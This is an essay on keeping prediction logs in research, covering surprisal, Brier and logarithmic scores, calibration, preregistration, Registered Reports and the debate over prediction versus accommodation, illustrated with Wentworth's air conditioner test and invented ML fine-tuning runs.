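Wentworth's stopping rule did not ensure that the temperature had settled. Before the test, a commenter had asked for an objective rule, and Wentworth promised to stop when the temperature changed by less than his measurement error over 15 minutes. After the test, another commenter pointed out that buildings take around a day to adjust. On a simple model of that adjustment, a room still 10°F from its final temperature would drift by about 0.1°F in 15 minutes, so it would meet the rule almost at once. In practice, the length of each run depended partly on Wentworth's meetings.

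The need for Wentworth to measure the room with the unit off before posting a number is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. One commenter had asked beforehand where the one-hose unit would draw its extra air from, and how warm it would be there. But others worried about leaks in the cardboard, faulty thermometers and the unit reaching its lowest setting. Wentworth had also thought about neighbours, and planned to air out the apartment so that he wouldn't suck in their cool air. The question about neighbouring air stands out now because we know the result, as the O-ring does in the Challenger story.

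### Which number to believe

Wentworth then compared the indoor temperatures on high fan with the control run. The room ended at 68.9°F with the unit off, 66.3°F with one hose and 63.8°F with two. By this measure, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, almost exactly the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not registered it, but he thought it was more accurate than the registered one.

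The suspicion was fair. He had made the control run in the evening, when it was 82°F outside, and the other runs mostly at 85°F to 88°F. The room would presumably have been warmer with the unit off in the afternoon, so this comparison gives the air conditioner too little credit with either number of hoses. That inflates the ratio between them. A commenter corrected for it by subtracting the control run's 13.1°F from each of the original gaps:

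| How to compute the gain from a second hose | Low fan | High fan |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between indoors and outdoors, as registered | 10% | 19% |
| The same gap, minus the gap in the control run | about 30% | about 60% |
| Indoor temperature compared with the control run | not reported | 96% |

In the middle row, Wentworth's 50% prediction fails at one fan setting and succeeds at the other. A different commenter, who rejected the control run as a baseline, fitted a simple equation for how fast the room was cooling and again got roughly a doubling. The commenter who had raised the slow response of buildings added that their own measurements, made with fairly expensive equipment, had been uncertain by about 1°C (1.8°F), which is large compared with the effects in question, 2.6°F and 5.1°F.

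Christiano's reasoning can be checked separately from his number because he had written down the formula. The exhaust measured 98°F to 100°F with one hose, far below the 130°F he had guessed from an online comment, and with the measured temperatures his formula gives a gain of 75% to 180%. Someone with experience in energy efficiency also pointed out that he had overlooked how blowing air out of a house reduces the amount that leaks out on its own, so the extra warm air coming in is only about half of what the fan removes. Christiano concluded that his two errors had roughly cancelled. After a further correction for humidity, he put the typical loss at 35% to 40%, or a gain of about 54% to 67% from a second hose. By then his best guess was above Wentworth's threshold, because of the arguments in the comments rather than the measurements.

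### Did Wentworth rescue his conclusion?

One commenter was annoyed that Wentworth conceded a much weaker effect than he had predicted, but then switched to "a different analysis" that let him keep his original claim. The complaint has some merit. The control run in the table can be used in more than one way, and Wentworth picked the one that came closest to his median. He gave that result only for the high fan setting. He also wrote that he would start to doubt that a second hose is worth about $20 on a $300 to $500 machine only if the gain were well below 30%. Both registered results were below 30%, and he had not named that cutoff before the test.

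In his defence, the control run exposed a fault in the measure that any honest reader would want to correct. He also published the numbers that let others redo the calculation and find his correction too generous. It would have been a mistake to keep believing in 10% and 19% just because he had registered the measure. The data support a gain larger than those figures but are too rough to show that it is double.

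In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth's rule for such cases is to keep a mental count of the registered analyses he throws out, and to check occasionally whether he is steering away from a conclusion he dislikes. He added one after this test and admitted he was slightly concerned that he was avoiding evidence against his view. The rule is sensible, but memory can distort the count just as it can distort a prediction. A column in the log would be better, noting whether each change of criterion helped or hurt the author's prediction. If such changes were equally likely to help or hurt, nine or more out of ten would help only about 1% of the time.

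Even honest changes will probably favour the author, because people look harder for faults in a measure when its result contradicts their prediction. If the registered gain had been 110%, Wentworth would have had much less reason to ask what the control run meant. Deciding in advance what a control run must show for the main result to count would reduce this bias.

His main lesson was that the first measure anyone picks will fail to capture what they meant it to. He said he already knew this and was embarrassed not to have given it more weight. If so, 90% was too high from the start, even if a second hose does help. Someone who is 95% sure that a second hose helps a lot, but thinks an untried measure has a one-in-three chance of missing the effect, should give the registered prediction about 63%. Separate entries for the effect and the measure would have shown, before the experiment began,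 that the measure was the weak point.

The temperature readings could not settle whether buyers would pay for a second hose if they understood the problem, which was Wentworth's real claim, let alone whether people will notice dangerous faults in AI. One commenter had known about two-hose units and bought a one-hose model anyway, because it was cheaper and easier to set up each day. Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth still cited the episode as an example of buyers missing a product's faults. He put "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being basically right that it is generally easy to check whether a solution is good.

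### When the criterion is bad

Wentworth's prediction failed by the rule he had set, so a log should record it as a miss at 90%. Marking it ambiguous would hide a real error, since he was overconfident about what his own measure would show. But because the criterion was a bad test of his belief about hoses, the low score doesn't show whether that belief was right and is no reason to abandon it.

The written plan did make the change of measure visible. Without it, Wentworth could have reported 2.6°F and 5.1°F as the result of the experiment, and readers could not have known that he had first chosen a measure that gave 10% and 19%. He might have misremembered which measure he chose first himself.

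Someone who thinks of a new measure after seeing the result can still make a proper prediction by writing it down and then running the experiment again. One commenter proposed setting the thermostat to the same temperature every day, alternating between one hose and two, and using a $30 meter to record the electricity used. The commenter was unsure about registering a forecast, but promised to think about one if Wentworth agreed to run the test.

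## Measuring how surprising a result was

Someone who records credences can put a number on each surprise. The usual one is the surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A result the forecaster thought 50% likely has 1 bit of surprisal, a result at 25% has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds one more. A result the forecaster was certain of has none.

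Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, compare the number of bits to a run of heads from a fair coin, so ten bits is as surprising as ten heads in a row. They use this comparison to interpret p-values, which give the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the analysis are correct. The usual cutoff for a "significant" result, p = 0.05, corresponds to 4.32 bits. That is only slightly more surprising than four heads in a row, which few people would take as evidence that a coin is biased.

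### A surprise that shrinks in memory

Suppose Tom fine-tunes the model again, this time on 20,000 medical questions, and writes down credences for three outcomes:

| Outcome | Tom's credence | Surprisal if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises by more than two points | 80% | 0.32 bits |
| Accuracy stays within two points | 15% | 2.74 bits |
| Accuracy falls by more than two points | 5% | 4.32 bits |

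He can also calculate his expected surprise by weighting each surprisal by its credence and adding the results: 0.80 × 0.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.88 bits.

Accuracy falls, and the surprisal is 4.32 bits, which is 3.4 more than Tom expected. If he had kept no record, and hindsight bias led him to remember giving a fall 30%, the surprisal would seem to be only 1.74 bits. He would also have to remember his other credences as lower, to offset the extra 25 points. If he remembered them all as lower in proportion, his expected surprisal would seem to have been 1.32 bits. The fall would then look only 0.4 bits more surprising than an average result, which is too little to make anyone stop work and investigate.

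### Scores that reward honest credences

To judge a forecaster over many results, we can average the surprisals. This average is the logarithmic score, and lower is better, although some writers flip the sign. Its main rival is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A credence of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's own version also counts the squared error on "no", which doubles every figure.)

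Squaring the difference may look like a needless complication. But if forecasters were scored on the plain difference, they would do best by exaggerating, as Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, points out. Suppose Tom is 70% sure that his next run will beat the last one. The table gives the score he should expect for four credences he might write down:

| Credence he writes down | Plain difference | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
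|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 bits |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.88 bits |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 1.10 bits |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

By the plain difference, his best move is to claim certainty. By the other two, it is to write down what he believes. The algebra for the Brier score is short. If Tom believes q and writes p, he expects

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

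He can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. For the logarithmic score, raising p slightly lowers his expected surprisal from cases where the event happens, in proportion to q/p, and increases it from cases where the event doesn't happen, in proportion to (1 − q)/(1 − p). These effects balance only when p equals q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score "strictly proper" if only an honest forecast gets the best expected result.

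This guarantee assumes that the forecaster cares about the score itself. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a World Cup prediction tournament in the mathematics department at York. People close to the top near the end had a reason to exaggerate their probabilities, because only a gamble could win them the tournament. MacKay, who was leading in 2010, switched to more cautious probabilities for the last few games and noticed that they were almost exactly the bookmakers'. The runner-up had been copying the bookmakers throughout. A research group that gives a prize to its best forecaster would create the same incentives, unless everyone had to submit all their forecasts at the start.

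### How the two scores treat a confident miss

The scores differ most when someone is nearly certain and wrong:

| Credence in a claim that proves false | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 bits |
| 90% | 0.81 | 3.32 bits |
| 99% | 0.98 | 6.64 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 9.97 bits |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

When a prediction turns out wrong, the Brier score gives almost the same penalty whether the forecaster was 99% or 99.9% confident, although the second forecaster allowed only a tenth of the chance of being wrong. The logarithmic score penalizes the second forecaster by 3.3 bits more, and its penalty for a wrong prediction made with 100% confidence is infinite.

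Kolassa uses an invented record of 64 predictions to show how much Brier and logarithmic scores can disagree. The forecaster gave eight events a 0% chance, and two of them happened. She gave eight others a 100% chance, and one didn't happen. Her Brier score is 0.199, better than the 0.249 she would have got by giving the overall success rate every time, but her logarithmic score is infinite, the worst possible. Both scores are reasonable, because she could tell likely events from unlikely ones but would have gone bankrupt betting on the outcomes she was certain of. York switched to logarithmic scores after 2014, and MacKay reports that some players made predictions with complete certainty near the end and finished on minus infinity. Anyone who logs experiments should avoid 0% and 100%, if only because the test script might have a bug.

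With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic and Brier scores can rank forecasters differently even when no forecaster is certain of the result. In MacKay's example, one forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance of beating Ghana, with 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss. Another gives 55%, 45% and zero. If Brazil wins, the second forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, because they gave a win the higher probability. The first gets the better Brier score, because it also counts the squared errors on the draw and the loss, and the second had put 45% on a draw. MacKay thinks it rather unfair to score people on the probabilities they gave to outcomes that didn't happen.

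For measured quantities, it may be better to consider more than the probability of the exact result, because a near miss deserves some credit. Ines had given credences for her probe reaching each of five scores, from 93% for at least 60% down to 10% for at least 80%. If she had asked only whether it would reach 70%, her Brier score would be 0.42 whether the probe got 69% or 50%. Averaged over all five thresholds, her Brier score is 0.12 for a result of 69% and 0.43 for 50%. The continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend for forecasts of quantities, extends this to every possible threshold.

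### Twenty predictions at 90%

A good score depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such predictions come true. You can't judge calibration from a single miss, as Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out in *Calibration of Probabilities*, but a log of many predictions can show that it is poor.

Suppose Tom's log has twenty predictions at 90%. If he is well calibrated, he should expect two misses. If the misses are also independent, he has about a 12% chance of having none and about a 4% chance of having five or more. Five misses would therefore be decent evidence that he is overconfident. With six, his Brier score would be 0.25, the same as if he had written 50% every time.

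A log this small often fails to reveal overconfidence, though. If Tom's 90% predictions come true only 80% of the time, he will still have two or fewer misses in about a fifth of such logs, and five or more in only 37%. In a real log, the twenty predictions are also likely to be spread over several credences, with perhaps four at each. A hundred predictions at 90% would be a much better test, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have sixteen or more misses about 4% of the time, while one who is right 80% of the time would have that many about 87% of the time.

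Misses in research are often not independent. If Tom's twenty predictions cover five datasets, with four predictions for each, one mislabelled dataset could cause four misses. In the extreme case where each group of four succeeds or fails together, he should still expect two misses on average, but the chance of five or more rises to 8%. He would do better to count such a log as five predictions.

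Most people have reason to doubt how well they judge their own uncertainty, according to research that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed in 1976. When people were asked for ranges that should contain quantities such as a country's population 98% of the time, their ranges missed the true value 20% to 50% of the time. Weather forecasters, who had years of practice, were quite well calibrated when they gave probabilities of events such as rain, but the review found little research on how well training works for others.

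People get little of this practice in daily life because they don't naturally group events by how probable they had seemed. In *Attribution Theory and Judgment under Uncertainty*, Fischhoff quotes Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's point that, as a result, someone could be right about only half of the things they were 90% sure of and never find out. Sites like Fatebook do this grouping for their users and chart the results.

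### Vague forecasts

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a promising training run from a hopeless one. If 60% of a group's runs beat the previous run, anyone can be calibrated by predicting 60% before each one. Brier made the same point in 1950 and added that the most useful forecasts tend to be those near 0% or 100%.

Kolassa shows how to separate the two abilities by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

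Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the penalty for bad calibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the credit for sorting events into groups that turn out differently, and uncertainty measures how hard the questions were. In the record of 64 predictions, reliability is 0.012, resolution is 0.061 and uncertainty is 0.249. Someone who said "60%" every time would have a reliability penalty near zero and a resolution of exactly zero.

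Vagueness also protects a forecaster from surprise. Suppose Ines and Tom both forecast the accuracy of the next model, and Ines gives 20% to each of five bands:

| Accuracy | Ines | Tom | Ines's surprisal | Tom's surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 20% | 5% | 2.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 45% to 55% | 20% | 10% | 2.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 55% to 65% | 20% | 20% | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 65% to 75% | 20% | 50% | 2.32 bits | 1.00 bits |
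| Above 75% | 20% | 15% | 2.32 bits | 2.74 bits |

Ines expects 2.32 bits and will get exactly that whatever happens. The number is fairly high, but no result can surprise her more than any other. *A surprising result about surprise index* (2024) explains an index that captures this, which the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in 1948. The index is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the outcomes, divided by the probability of the one that occurred. For Ines it is always 1, as it would be if she had spread her credence evenly over a thousand bands. For the fall in accuracy that Tom had put at 5%, it is 13.3.

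Comparing the two forecasts on the same result shows how much Ines loses by being vague. If the model scores 70%, Tom is ahead by 1.32 bits, because he gave the right band two and a half times the probability that she did. If it scores 40%, he is behind by 2 bits. By his own credences, he should gain about 0.4 bits per forecast on average, or 8 bits over twenty similar ones. If he knows no more than she does, his confidence will lower his score instead. Ines did nothing wrong if she had no idea what would happen, but the comparison would show that she had less to contribute.

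A wide range can hide vagueness better than an even spread does. The prediction "Accuracy will be between 20% and 90%, and I'm 95% sure" will almost certainly earn a Brier score of 0.0025, which looks very good, but any colleague would have scored about as well on the same question. This is why NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, advises against comparing Brier scores across different sets of events.

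### Baselines and rivals

When no colleague has made a forecast to compare against, a simple rule can serve as the baseline. Weather forecasters use the historical frequency of rain, and Tom might use the share of past runs that beat the run before them. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. It is zero for a forecaster who matches the baseline and negative for one who does worse.

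Brier gives an example of ten forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill score is 0.55. But nobody could have known beforehand that it would rain exactly three times. If it had rained 20% of the time in the historical records, a baseline of 20% would have scored 0.44 and the skill score would be 0.57. The difference is small here, but a baseline picked after the results are in uses information that wasn't available to the forecaster, so the baseline should go in the log with the predictions.

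A weak baseline makes every forecaster look better, but some still score below it. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of how well AI systems forecast world events, gives a forecaster who abstains a skill score of zero. In a worked example, a forecaster who gives the eventual Super Bowl winner 15% and another team 55% scores below zero, which is worse than abstaining. At York, MacKay used an equal chance of a win, a draw and a loss as the baseline, and about half of the top 15 to 20 players did worse.

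A forecaster can beat a rival mostly by luck. MacKay imagines one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is always off by ten percentage points. When the true probabilities are near 50%, the worse forecaster wins about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and over 20 questions wins about a quarter of the time and ties another 16%. As a rule of thumb, when two people's credences typically differ by about ten points, a gap of more than 0.02 between their average Brier scores over 100 questions is good evidence that one is better. MacKay won in 2010 by 0.002 and concludes that he was probably lucky.

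### Finding the cause of a surprise

Even a careful measure of Tom's surprise at the fall in accuracy doesn't explain why it fell. Larger training sets may actually reduce accuracy, or the test script may have a bug. The fall may also be due to chance, since outcomes he gives a 5% probability should happen about one time in twenty.

Suppose he had put the probability of a bug at 10%, and thinks that a fall has a 50% chance with a bug and a 5% chance without one. The probability of a bug and a fall is then 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the probability of a fall without a bug is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. By Bayes' rule, seeing the fall raises the probability of a bug to 0.05/0.095, or about 53%. He should take a bug seriously, but if he announced that a bug was the explanation, he would be almost as likely to be wrong as right. His forecast of 5% for a fall was also mistaken, because it assumed that the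 script worked. Allowing for a bug, he should have given a fall 9.5%, and the surprisal would have been 3.40 bits.

Now suppose the chance of a fall is 5% whether or not there is a bug. The surprisal goes back up to 4.32 bits, but the probability of a bug stays at 10% because the result is no evidence either way. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticises surprisal for confusing how improbable an observation is with how much someone learns from it. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare eighteen mathematical definitions of surprise. One of them, Bayes factor surprise, divides the probability of an observation if the environment has changed by its probability if it hasn't. The same ratio for Tom's bug is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, and this ratio, rather than the surprisal, determines how far he should change his mind.

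Rafi and Greenland similarly point out that a surprising result in a statistical test counts against the hypothesis and all the background assumptions taken together. Wentworth's air conditioner prediction illustrates this. Someone might be 95% sure that a second hose helps a lot, but think there is a one-in-three chance that the measure would miss the effect. If the prediction fails, their doubt about the hose should rise only from 5% to about 14%, while their confidence that the measure is faulty should rise from 33% to 91%.

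People often skip this calculation because an explanation comes to mind first. Fischhoff describes research in which people rarely attributed an unexpected result to chance, because they could always find a cause for it. During the Second World War, Londoners had theories about where German bombs fell and used them to decide where to live. Later analysis found the pattern was close to random.

Tom can learn more from another test than from a better theory. He could run the script on the original model, which scored 58% before. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of scoring about 58% again if there is no bug, and a 30% chance if there is one. A score of about 58% would then lower the probability of a bug from 53% to 26%, and any other score would raise it to 94%. He should write down the 95% and 30% estimates before he runs the script.

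## Preregistration and the order of prediction and result

Tom's notebook gives other people little reason to believe him, because they can't check its dates or see how many failed predictions he left out of his paper. A prediction also doesn't specify how he will analyse the data, so he can change his analysis after seeing them.

Suppose Tom wants to know whether rewording the training questions makes his fine-tuned model more accurate. He can count only the model's first answer or the best of three. He can keep or drop the ambiguous test questions, and look at every medical topic or only cardiology. He could defend any of these choices. But if rewording does nothing, each analysis at the usual 5% cutoff has a 1 in 20 chance of showing a "significant" effect. With two independent analyses, the chance of at least one such result is about 1 in 10, and with six it is a little over 1 in 4 (Simmons,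 Nelson and Simonsohn, 2021, *Pre-registration*). Tom's analyses would overlap, so his risk would grow more slowly.

Psychologists call it p-hacking when a researcher tries several analyses, finds a decent argument for the one that gave the interesting result, and later forgets the others. Simmons and two colleagues think honest researchers find this hard to avoid. In an earlier paper, they needed only moderate p-hacking to get statistically significant evidence that listening to particular songs changes people's ages.

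### What a registered plan fixes

Researchers preregister their hypothesis, the conditions they will compare, the outcome and how they will score it, any control variables, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the exact statistical test. They can do this by answering nine questions on AsPredicted, a site that Simmons and colleagues built.

They illustrate the precision a plan needs with an invented study of whether sad people prefer the colour blue:

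| Item | Too loose | Precise enough |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Preference for blue | Rating of blue on a seven-point scale, minus the average rating of red, orange and purple |
| Exclusions | Inattentive participants | Anyone who fails at least two of three attention checks before the study's video |
| Sample size | 100 to 200 people | Stop at 150 |

A plan can include branches for things nobody can know yet. For example, researchers might define an outlier as any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and commit to one test if there are more than two outliers and another otherwise.

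Simmons and colleagues want preregistration plans to be short, so that reviewers can compare them easily with the finished paper. They advise leaving out the theory behind the hypothesis and the reasons for the sample size, because neither leaves room for p-hacking. But a prediction log needs some of what they leave out, such as the reason for a prediction. A researcher who wants both to convince readers and to learn from surprises should keep a plan and a log.

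The researchers can still run any other analysis, as long as they report it as exploratory. They can also depart from the plan if they say how and why they did so, and whether it affected the results.

### From a private log to a Registered Report

Each of these records guards against a different failure:

| Record | Main failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Private log | False memory of what its author expected |
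| Informal preregistration, such as a forum post | Selective reporting, because readers can ask what happened to a failed prediction |
| Registry entry with a full plan | Flexible analysis, if someone compares the paper with the plan |
| Registered Report | Publication bias, because the journal commits to the paper before anyone knows the result |

John Wentworth's air conditioner post was an informal preregistration. He specified the measure and the threshold, but not how he would use a control run. A registry entry might have made him decide this, but it would not have required any journal to publish a disappointing result. That limitation is serious in medicine, where journals have published 98% of positive antidepressant trials and only 48% of negative ones, according to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*.

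A Registered Report closes this gap by moving peer review to before data collection. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney et al., 2025) describes the procedure. The researchers submit their introduction, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. If the reviewers think the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal guarantees publication whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods and discuss the results appropriately. Once the journal has made this guarantee, the researchers can make only minor changes, which the editor must approve. They can add exploratory analyses at the end.

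When the finished paper comes back, reviewers check that the hypotheses haven't changed. According to one journal's *Registered Reports Guidelines*, they also check conditions that don't depend on which hypothesis is true, such as whether the positive controls worked. In Tom's study, a positive control might be a model known to be better, which his test should score higher. Because reviewers agree on these conditions in advance, the researchers can't call the measure faulty only when they dislike the result.

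*Cortex* launched the Registered Reports format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces an earlier prototype to the mid-1970s, when Martin Johnson introduced it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

None of these records fixes a badly designed experiment. Simmons and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know whether thinking about water makes people less thirsty, and who "primes" the idea by having participants drink eight glasses of it. She could register that study perfectly, even though drinking the water would itself reduce thirst. Registration also doesn't stop someone from inventing data, or from running many registered studies and publishing only the one that worked. Simmons and colleagues worry less about unpublished studies than about p-hacking, because a researcher testing a false hypothesis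 would need twenty registered studies on average to get one significant result. That is less reassuring for Tom, who can finish a training run in an afternoon, than for a researcher whose studies take months.

### Hypothesising after the results are known

When Ines's fine-tuned model got worse, she decided within a minute that 2,000 examples had been too few. If she now opens a paper with "We hypothesised that small training sets reduce accuracy", readers will think she made a risky prediction and was right. In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice "hypothesising after the results are known" and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. *The Costs of HARKing*, by Mark Rubin, compares it to a Texan who fires at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes and tells his friends he is a good shot.

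*When Does HARKing Hurt?* counts dropping a hypothesis because the data didn't support it as a form of HARKing, along with finding a suitable hypothesis in the literature afterwards and presenting it as the original one. Hindsight bias makes it easier to do any of this without meaning to deceive.

Kerr thought scientists should not present a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as if they had formed it beforehand, and listed twelve possible harms of doing so. Rubin (2022) disputes that list. Part of the disagreement is about whether it matters at all which came first, the hypothesis or the result. The philosophical survey *State of the field* describes a scientist who falsely says that she predicted her result. Most people feel that she has claimed more support for her theory than the result gives it. But if a result supports a theory just as much when the theory was fitted to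 it as when she predicted it, her lie makes no difference to the strength of the evidence.

### Does a prediction count for more?

Philosophers use the term "accommodation" for building a theory to fit known facts. Suppose Tom and Ines both study how accuracy depends on the number of training questions. After four runs, Tom writes down a rule that accuracy rises by three points whenever the training set doubles, and his rule predicts the next six runs to within a point. Ines writes down her rule only after seeing all ten results, and it also fits them to within a point. Whose forecast for the eleventh run should a reader trust more?

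Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, would favor Tom's rule, at least if the reader knows nothing about how either of them found their rule. His argument starts from coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reads the results back and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results beforehand, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out right. People Maher asked gave the 100th toss about a 50% chance of heads in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

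He explains this with Bayes' rule. Before the tosses, we think it very unlikely that anyone has a reliable way to predict a coin. But the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 630 billion billion billion. Even a sceptic who thought there was only one chance in a trillion that a reliable method existed should now be almost certain that this person has one. After ten correct guesses, the same sceptic should still put it down to luck. Reading back known results is no evidence of such a method, because anybody can do it.

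Maher argues that chemists reasoned this way about Dmitri Mendeleyev, who in 1871 arranged 62 known elements in a periodic table and described three undiscovered ones to fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical until someone found the first, and after the second they expected the third. Two more elements hardly changed the amount of data, so Maher thinks the success of Mendeleyev's method impressed them. Historians disagree about whether the predictions mattered so much, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018).

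Maher acknowledges that the argument has limits. If we are already sure that a method is reliable, or sure that it is guesswork, we learn nothing more about it from a successful prediction. The philosopher Marc Lange found another limit by changing the coin's results so that tails and heads strictly alternate. In that case, we trust the person who watched the tosses about as much as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Similarly, if the ten accuracy scores climb in an obvious straight line, Ines's rule loses little credibility by coming after them.

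### The case that timing is irrelevant

Suppose Ines wrote down exactly the same rule as Tom. They then make the same forecast for the eleventh run, and a reader who knows about both can't sensibly give that forecast two different probabilities. John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on probability as well as economics, argued in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. Tom, for example, might have seen other models improve by three points per doubling, but that would support Ines's rule as much as his. If Tom's rule was just a lucky guess, the fact that he made it before seeing the data gives it no extra support.

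Data can support a theory that was designed to fit them, as Colin Howson's example of an urn shows. If we draw many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 30% of them are black, we can propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though we built it entirely from them. The example refutes those defenders of prediction who went further than Maher and held that a theory gets no support at all from facts it was designed to fit.

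However, Howson's example works because we already know the form of the hypothesis and are missing only one number. Ines could have chosen among thousands of possible curves. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that accommodation can go wrong in cases like hers. Real measurements contain random error, so a rule that follows every bump in the ten scores has partly fitted the noise, which won't repeat in the eleventh. Tom could not have fitted the noise in six results he hadn't seen.

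They build on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

score = ln Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and a higher score is better. Tom's straight line has two parameters, a starting level and a slope. If the logarithm for all ten runs is −14, his score is −16. Suppose Ines's curve has seven parameters and a logarithm of −11. Her score is −18, so we should expect her curve to predict worse than Tom's line, even though it fits slightly better.

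A reader who can see both rules can do this calculation and ignore who wrote their rule first. If the rules are in sealed envelopes, Tom's record of predicting six results is a good reason to prefer his. Hitchcock and Sober therefore don't think that prediction is always better than accommodation. Ines could also protect herself by fitting her curve to some of the runs and testing it on the rest.

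### Caplan's psychological explanation

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, accepts that it makes no logical difference whether a prediction comes before or after the result, but he still wants scientists to predict publicly. His example is Einstein, who predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight before astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919. Caplan says the measurements would have been equally good evidence if Einstein had waited for them and then shown that they fitted his theory. But people tend to interpret facts in favour of their own views, which is harder once they have said in public what they expect.

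For the training runs, Caplan's view implies that Ines's rule is as good as Tom's if she reasoned honestly, but that we should doubt whether she did, because she may have tried nine rules and forgotten eight. A commenter on the post adds that explanations made after the result would be hard to weigh even for someone with no bias in their own favour, because nobody writes down all their earlier beliefs.

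Einstein's example also shows what a public prediction can leave open, since he had specified the number but nobody had set a rule for excluding data. One of the three sets of eclipse measurements appeared to contradict him, and the astronomers discarded it because the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether they had good enough grounds.

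Publicly predicting a result can create bias, because it gives the scientist a motive to make the data agree. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2021) argues that data are therefore less likely to be manipulated or fabricated when the hypothesis was devised afterward to fit them. If Tom ran the last six tests himself, a reader should want to see his raw scores.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The date would add little or nothing for a reader who knew every rule Ines had tried and every reason Tom had. Real readers know much less, so the date gives them evidence about how the researcher arrived at the theory. For the same reason, a registered plan can be worth more than a correct prediction, since it shows which choices the researcher made before seeing the data.

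### The objection from exploration

The most common complaint Simmons and colleagues hear is that preregistration stops researchers from exploring their data. They reply that it only lets readers tell which findings the researchers planned, and they think it even makes exploring easier. A researcher who expects an effect on one measure but is unsure about a second might leave the second out, for fear that including it will look like p-hacking. If she registers the first as her test and labels the second exploratory, she can collect both and still get credit for her prediction.

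This is right about what the rules allow, but it doesn't show that editors and readers treat exploratory findings fairly. Readers could easily come to take a label that means "tentative" to mean "unimportant". There is a little evidence against the worry that registered studies make dull papers. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) found that registered studies took no longer to publish than similar unregistered ones and scored better on several measures of impact. But every registered study in their sample had been published and had won a badge or a prize for being registered. The disadvantage may also be greater in fields such as interpretability, where much of the work is exploratory.

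Preregistration works poorly for some research. For data that already exist, such as supermarket sales, Simmons and colleagues suggest running thousands of reasonable analyses and showing all the results side by side, so readers can see whether the finding depends on a particular choice of analysis.

### Do registered studies report fewer successes?

If registration prevents p-hacking and selective reporting, registered studies should support their hypotheses less often. A 2021 comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues, described by van den Akker and colleagues, found that the data supported 44% of hypotheses in published Registered Reports in psychology, compared with 96% in ordinary papers.

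The 96% rate of supported hypotheses is implausibly high. Psychologists often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and many studies fall short of that. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies that met this target would support only about 80% of them. Researchers must be leaving out failures, adjusting their analyses or choosing their hypotheses after seeing the results.

The format's share of the 52-point gap is harder to determine. Scheel's team drew the 152 ordinary papers at random from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis" and did not match them to the Registered Reports by topic. They counted only the first hypothesis each paper tested. Reviewers had also changed the Registered Reports before data collection, and researchers may choose the format when they doubt an effect or want to check someone else's finding.

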